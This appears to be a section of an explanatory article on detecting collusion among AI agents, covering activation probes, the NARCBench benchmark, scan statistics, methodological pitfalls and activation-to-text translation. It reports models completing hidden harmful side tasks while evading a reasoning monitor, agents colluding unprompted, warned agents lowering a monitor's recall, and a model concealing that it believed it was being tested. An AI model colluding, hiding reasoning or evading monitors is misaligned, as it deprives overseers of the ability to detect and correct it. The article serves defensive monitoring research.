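A model can benefit from encoded reasoning only if it can think in the code, which is harder than translating text into it. Anwar and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that tested whether models can do this. Guo, Sleight and Roger found that models of the time struggled to reason in ciphers. Zolkowski and colleagues found that models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the reasoning became longer or more complex.

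Those results are weak reassurance about the much more capable models of late 2026. The newer experiment with GPT-4.1 shows that a few thousand examples can teach a model to write a secret in cipher and read it back. But it measured only whether the model could recover the secret. It didn't compare how well the model solved the programming problems in cipher and in English, so it doesn't show how much ability a model loses by reasoning in cipher.

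Models can also avoid monitoring without a code, by leaving things out of the trace. In one test in the September system card, Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. With the most effective prompts testers found, it succeeded in 16–17% of attempts. It wrote very little reasoning even at the highest effort setting, so a paraphraser or a sentinel would have had almost no text to work on. Its success rate hardly changed when Anthropic switched extended reasoning off.

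The April risk report on Mythos Preview explains that if the model doesn't write a reasoning step down, it has to do that step internally in a single pass through the network, which limits how complex its hidden reasoning can be. Anthropic therefore expects the model to be significantly worse at covert tasks that need many sequential steps than at the same tasks done openly. It also warns that some harmful behavior, such as subtly underperforming on a test, may not need many steps.

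## Reading the models' internal activations

A model that leaves a reasoning step out of its trace still has to compute that step, so the auditor can look for it in the model's activations. Checking activations is more urgent with recent models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

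An auditor with access to the activations has two main options. One is to train a probe, a small classifier meant to detect a particular state such as "this agent is colluding". The other is to have a second model translate the activations into text.

### How an activation probe works

For each token it processes, every layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers. Rose and colleagues record these numbers at the last token of each agent's public message, in five layers near the middle of the model. They then take examples from colluding and honest agents, put all the numbers on a common scale, and fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two groups. An agent's score is

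s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …,

where the z's are its activations and the w's are the weights. With activations of 1.2, −0.5 and 2.0 and weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the score is 0.72 + 0 + 1.6 = 2.32. Higher scores mean that the agent's internal state looks more like a colluder's.

More complicated probes mostly did worse. On Qwen3-32B, logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on tasks outside its training data, compared with 0.56 for a small neural network. The training data had only 36 runs with collusion, so the more flexible probes probably fitted accidental details.

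### From one score per agent to a verdict on the group

The auditor usually doesn't know which agents are colluding, or how many. A system of n agents has 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which comes to 11 for four agents and more than a million for 20.

Suppose honest agents' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and colluders' scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. An agent with score s then has a likelihood ratio of e^(2s − 2).

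| Agent | Score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 20.1 |
| B | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.05 |

If the scores are independent, a group's ratio is the product of its members' ratios. The ratio for A and B is about 99, and adding C lowers it to 20. The generalised likelihood ratio is the highest ratio for any group, so here it is about 99, with A and B as the suspects. Averaging the ratio over all 11 groups instead gives 12.

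The figure of 99 overstates the evidence because it is the best of 11 attempts, and an innocent group would get 11 attempts too. The auditor therefore has to use control runs to set a threshold for it. The average needs no such correction if the two distributions are right, because its expected value for innocent agents is then exactly 1, so it reaches 100 for them at most 1% of the time.

Neither method is best in every case. The table shows the recall of two simpler tests on 20 agents, with honest scores distributed as above and a false-positive rate of 1%.

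| Test | Two colluders, scores raised by 4 | Ten colluders, scores raised by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 94% | 32% |
| Sum of all scores | 30% | 85% |

Using the highest score works well when a few agents stand out, while using the sum works well when many agents differ slightly. An auditor who doesn't know which situation applies can't tell which test to use. For this reason, Rose and colleagues know of no single best test and think there probably isn't one. The same problem arises over time, since an agent may collude blatantly in one round or slightly in all of them.

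They therefore built a framework called HELIOS, which treats each agent's probe as a sensor and combines the readings in five ways:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, in a group of four.
- The Asymmetry Probe combines several measures of the scores' average and spread.
- Sorted Concatenation trains a classifier on all the agents' activations, ordered by score.
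- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are equivalent to generalised likelihood-ratio tests if the scores are normal and independent. As Rose and colleagues acknowledge, scores are seldom independent when the agents have read the same conversation, so the thresholds for both measures should also come from controls.

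Deception Split also assumes that exactly two agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman remove that assumption with a scan statistic, a method first developed to find unusual clusters on a map. For each possible group C of k suspects among n agents, it calculates

S(C) = (average score of the suspects − average score of the others) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k)).

Suppose five agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.1. The scan gives 2.01 for the top scorer alone, 2.92 for the top two, 2.19 for the top three and 1.45 for the top four, so it picks out the first two agents as suspects. The best group of any given size always consists of the highest scorers, so a scan of 20 agents has to compare only 19 groups instead of about a million.

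### Testing the probes on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues tested their methods on NARCBench, a benchmark they designed to show whether a probe trained on one kind of collusion can detect other kinds. Each run has four agents, and in the collusion runs, two of them have secret instructions and a private channel.

| Tier | Task | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Discuss a decision, such as who should receive a transplant, and vote on it | 50 with collusion, 50 without |
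| Transfer | Six other kinds of joint work, including code review, stock analysis and news writing | 36 with collusion, 36 without |
| Card game | Play blackjack while chatting at the table | 20 with collusion, 20 without |

In the card game, one colluder knows when the odds are good and tells the other through casual conversation, using a code the pair agreed on beforehand. Each pair invents its own code, so a detector can't learn a fixed set of signals.

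The researchers trained each probe only on the committees, then applied it unchanged to the other two tiers. They used four models whose weights are public. For each model, at least one method reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the committees. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods on the other tiers.

| Model | Transfer | Card game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
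| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

On the card game, the best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00, but which method was best varied between models. An auditor has to choose a method before seeing the answers, and none of the five scored above 0.77 on all four models.

A high AUROC also didn't guarantee that a method could catch most collusion with few false positives. On the transfer tasks with Llama, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion at a 1% false-positive rate, and 36 innocent runs are barely enough to measure a rate that low. Collusion was even harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, the five methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64 on the transfer tasks, though they still scored nearly 1.00 on the card game.

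### Could a reader have caught the card players?

Rose and colleagues also had language models judge the players' conversations. The table shows how many of the 20 collusion sessions each judge flagged, followed by how many of the 20 innocent ones.

| Information given to the judge | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No details of the threat | 1 and 0 | 20 and 20 |
| A description of the threat | 3 and 0 | 19 and 9 |
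| A description and examples from the card game | 2 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
| Examples from the committees | 1 and 0 | 11 and 0 |

Without examples, neither judge was useful. Qwen missed nearly everything, and Claude flagged too much. But Claude separated the sessions perfectly after seeing examples from the card game, even though each pair had its own code. The conversations therefore contained evidence of the signalling that a strong model could find when given examples. The last row is the fairest comparison with the probes, because the probes had also learned only from committees.

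The codes worked unevenly. If the second player was receiving the information, its bets should have risen and fallen with the odds. The correlation between bets and odds averaged 0.42 but ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 across the 20 sessions. Rose and colleagues counted every session as collusion because the agents were at least trying to signal. The near-perfect scores therefore show that a probe can detect when agents are part of a scheme, but don't establish that it can detect whether a message got through.

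### Collusion that nobody asked for

All the colluders in NARCBench had instructions to collude. To test collusion without instructions, Rose and colleagues ran an experiment much like Cahyono's, in which two agents approve each other's work even though the channel is too small for them to check it. At least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds. The probes trained on the committees transferred poorly to this experiment, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sorted Concatenation, 0.64 for Activation Alignment and about 0.5 for the other three.

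Agents mentioned the collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds when they justified their verdicts or reflected on the round. A text monitor might still have caught more of it by reading the agents' messages to each other. In episodes released from the original experiment, agents were open about colluding in those messages. Mohsin and Rahman found that a simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 on these episodes, while their own activation probe scored 0.50. Rose and colleagues also can't yet say how many of the 229 rounds involved deliberate collusion rather than poor judgement.

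They modelled their other attempt on the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Agents could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted one. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four examples are too few to draw conclusions from. The researchers had also trained the probes on a different model and cut its activations from 5,120 numbers to 2,880 to make them fit.

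### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

A probe trained to separate two groups can use any difference between them. In NARCBench, every colluder had received a secret instruction and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it.

Mohsin and Rahman tested this using their control agents that had refused the same instruction. The probe they trained by Rose and colleagues' method could not separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46, about the same as guessing. When the controls included these and other suspicious-looking agents, the probe caught only 6% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

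AcMAS, a detector by Xu and colleagues, flags an agent when its activations are too far from the average of normal agents. The code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman wrote their own version. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of agents coordinating for honest reasons, compared with 19% of ordinary agents.

They next trained a stronger probe with refusers among its innocent examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and caught 86% of attempts. But each refuser's prompt contained an extra sentence saying the agent had decided not to take part, so this probe might also have been using the prompt. To test this, they deleted the instructions and private messages, ran the agents' public messages through the model again, and scored the new activations. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

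The drop was smaller in three repetitions. The AUROC without the instructions was 0.75 on code reviews, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with a Mistral model. Part of each drop may come from the edit itself, since the probe was never trained on conversations without the instructions.

A comparison that needs no editing supports the same conclusion. Some agents had the colluders' prompt but made no private deal and didn't vote for the colluders' option. The probe flagged 59% of the runs with these agents, compared with 90% of the runs in which the colluders acted. It was therefore responding largely to the prompt and partly to the agents' behavior.

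Rose and colleagues took precautions against this kind of error, but the precautions don't rule it out. They gave all four agents the same final request, but the colluders' system prompt still contained the secret instruction, and the system prompt influences every later activation. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither half had a secret instruction, so this test could not have shown whether the main probe was detecting that instruction.

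The card game has the same weakness. Only the colluders had instructions to signal secretly, so a probe could reach an AUROC of 1.00 by detecting those instructions rather than any signalling. Rerunning the game with players who know a code but don't use it would show how much of the score depends on signalling itself.

The problem also affects how to interpret two results from Mohsin and Rahman's monitor. Their scan identified the colluders almost perfectly without being given the number of colluders, and their live alarm caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, usually in the same round that the instruction arrived. Both results mostly show that the monitor can detect which agents received the instruction.

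### Votes that give away the answer

Another pitfall is scoring a run after its outcome is known. Mohsin and Rahman counted collusion as successful if every colluder voted for the chosen option, so every successful run contained such votes by definition. A rule that simply flagged any committee with a vote for that option reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Language models that judged the transcripts scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

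According to Mohsin and Rahman, NARCBench's committee scores have this flaw. Rose and colleagues kept only the runs in which both colluders voted as instructed, so the votes would reveal the collusion. But they are inconsistent about when the activations were recorded. One passage says during the three rounds of discussion, in which case the probe had no votes to use, and another says during the final recommendations.

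The fix is to score every attempt, including those that fail, before its outcome is known. Early scoring also helps the auditor, because an alarm is more useful before a committee acts on a corrupted vote.

### When the text contains no evidence

Probes often look much better than monitors that read the transcript. In 57% of Mohsin and Rahman's collusion attempts, however, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote, so a text monitor had no such argument to find.

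To estimate how well any text monitor could do, the researchers had a language model label the position each agent took in every round, then trained a classifier on the labels. The language model agreed with the majority of three people on 97% of 60 sample messages. The classifier caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 86% for the probe. The public record therefore held little for text monitors to find, while the probe had indirect access to the instruction, so the gap between them doesn't show that the monitors analysed the text poorly.

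The 5% is not a strict limit, because a transcript contains more than positions. Tone or hesitation could reveal a colluder, and a classifier trained on the words themselves caught 20%. Most of the silent attempts failed, which made them less dangerous than they sound. Only 19% of the successful attempts involved no public argument.

### Evidence that decisions are readable

To separate the decision to collude from the instruction to do so, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same invitation to collude and told them the choice was theirs. They then trained a new probe to distinguish the agents that joined from those that refused. The probe could not use the prompt to do this, since it was the same for both groups.

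| Comparison (AUROC) | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that chose to join or refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Colluders and refusers, instructions present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instructions removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The 0.73 result is the best evidence here that the activations contain information about the decision itself, because the new probe kept more of its accuracy without the instructions. But the probe is not yet a good alarm, since it caught only 19% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate. Training it on more kinds of innocent agents raised that to 45%, while adding more examples of free choices didn't help. Its worst false alarms were agents that had privately agreed to do something honest.

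They also tested the fine-tuned agents described earlier, which had the goal trained into their weights and no mention of collusion in their prompts. The probe trained on instructed colluders distinguished these agents from others fine-tuned on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995. It scored 0.991 on messages written before any of the agents had argued for the option in public, so it was not just detecting their arguments.

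An auditor could not have used the probe's existing threshold, though, because it flagged 21% of the groups fine-tuned on honest replies and 28% of those with the original weights, along with every group that had the trained-in goal. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with that goal. The test covered ten scenarios, and the fine-tuning may have left traces of the colluders' writing style that a probe could mistake for a goal.

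An intervention gives some evidence that the model uses what the probe measures. When the researchers erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while the colluders were writing, the success rate fell from 41% to 26%. It was 43% when they erased a random direction instead. But adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude, so the direction may represent having a goal more than deciding to act on it.

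### Agents that know about the probe

Agents might also change their activations if they know someone is monitoring them. When Rose and colleagues told Qwen agents that they were being evaluated, AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for four of the five methods. When Mohsin and Rahman warned agents about their monitor, its recall fell from 87% to 71%, and it fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. False alarms almost disappeared too, because all the scores had dropped. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall.

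These agents had only a sentence or two of warning. An agent trained against the probe could be much harder to detect, but neither team tested one.

### A checklist for judging a collusion detector

Most of Mohsin and Rahman's controls also apply to detectors that use text or behavior. Someone judging a published result can go through the controls one by one.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Score all attempts before the outcome, including failures | A rule based only on the outcome does as well as the detector |
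| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | The detector flags them about as often as colluders |
| Remove the instruction and score the same messages again | The AUROC falls sharply |
| Compare agents that had the same prompt and chose differently | The detector gives them similar scores |
| Train a classifier on message length, speaking order and group size | It comes close to the detector |
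| Estimate how much evidence the transcript contains | A probe "beats" text monitors that had nothing to find |
| Test a goal that came from training, with no instruction | The detector misses it, or its threshold no longer works |
| Report recall at 1% and 0.1% false positives | The result gives only an AUROC, or has too few innocent runs |
| Reset the threshold for new wording and new tasks | The false-positive rate is higher than stated |

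Rose and colleagues' results suggest one more check, testing the detector on collusion that nobody requested. No detector described here passes every check.

### Translating activations into text

A probe can detect only the state it was trained to detect, whereas translating activations into text could reveal something the auditor had not thought to look for.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model to describe activations in words. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to retain information about the activation. The method doesn't need labeled examples.

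Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. In a separate exercise, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to the descriptions did better than those using other tools.

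Training doesn't reward the descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they became more informative anyway, but the setup resembles the experiments in which agents invent languages, since both networks are rewarded when the information gets through. In principle, the two networks could hide some of that information in word choices that mean nothing to a person. An auditor could check for this by paraphrasing the descriptions before reconstruction. If the reconstruction became much worse, the original wording would have carried information beyond its plain meaning.

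A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that leaves out groups of activations that give poor results. In their evaluations, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They present the work as preliminary.

Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within 18 months. One aim is to monitor activations for misaligned behavior that a model's outputs and written reasoning don't reveal. The team also investigates incidents in which models misbehaved, including cyber exploits against real systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

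### Who can use these methods

All these methods require the model's activations, which customers who use a model through a company's interface never see. Rose and colleagues identify four groups that can get them: companies that host their own agents, evaluators given internal access before a release, anyone running a model with public weights, and providers monitoring their own closed models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code, along with trained translators for popular open models.

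Groups of agents from different companies are harder to monitor because each provider can examine only its own model. The providers could share one score per agent, which would be enough for Peak Suspicion or a scan. They would first have to use innocent traffic from each model to put the scores on a common scale. Comparing the activations themselves would make little sense, since the same activation value can represent different things in different models.

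An auditor who can read a model's activations can usually read its prompts too, and doesn't need a probe to detect a secret instruction written there. Mohsin and Rahman therefore think current probes are mainly useful when the prompts don't reveal an agent's goal, either because an attacker has taken over the agent or slipped an instruction into its input, or because the agent acquired the goal in training.
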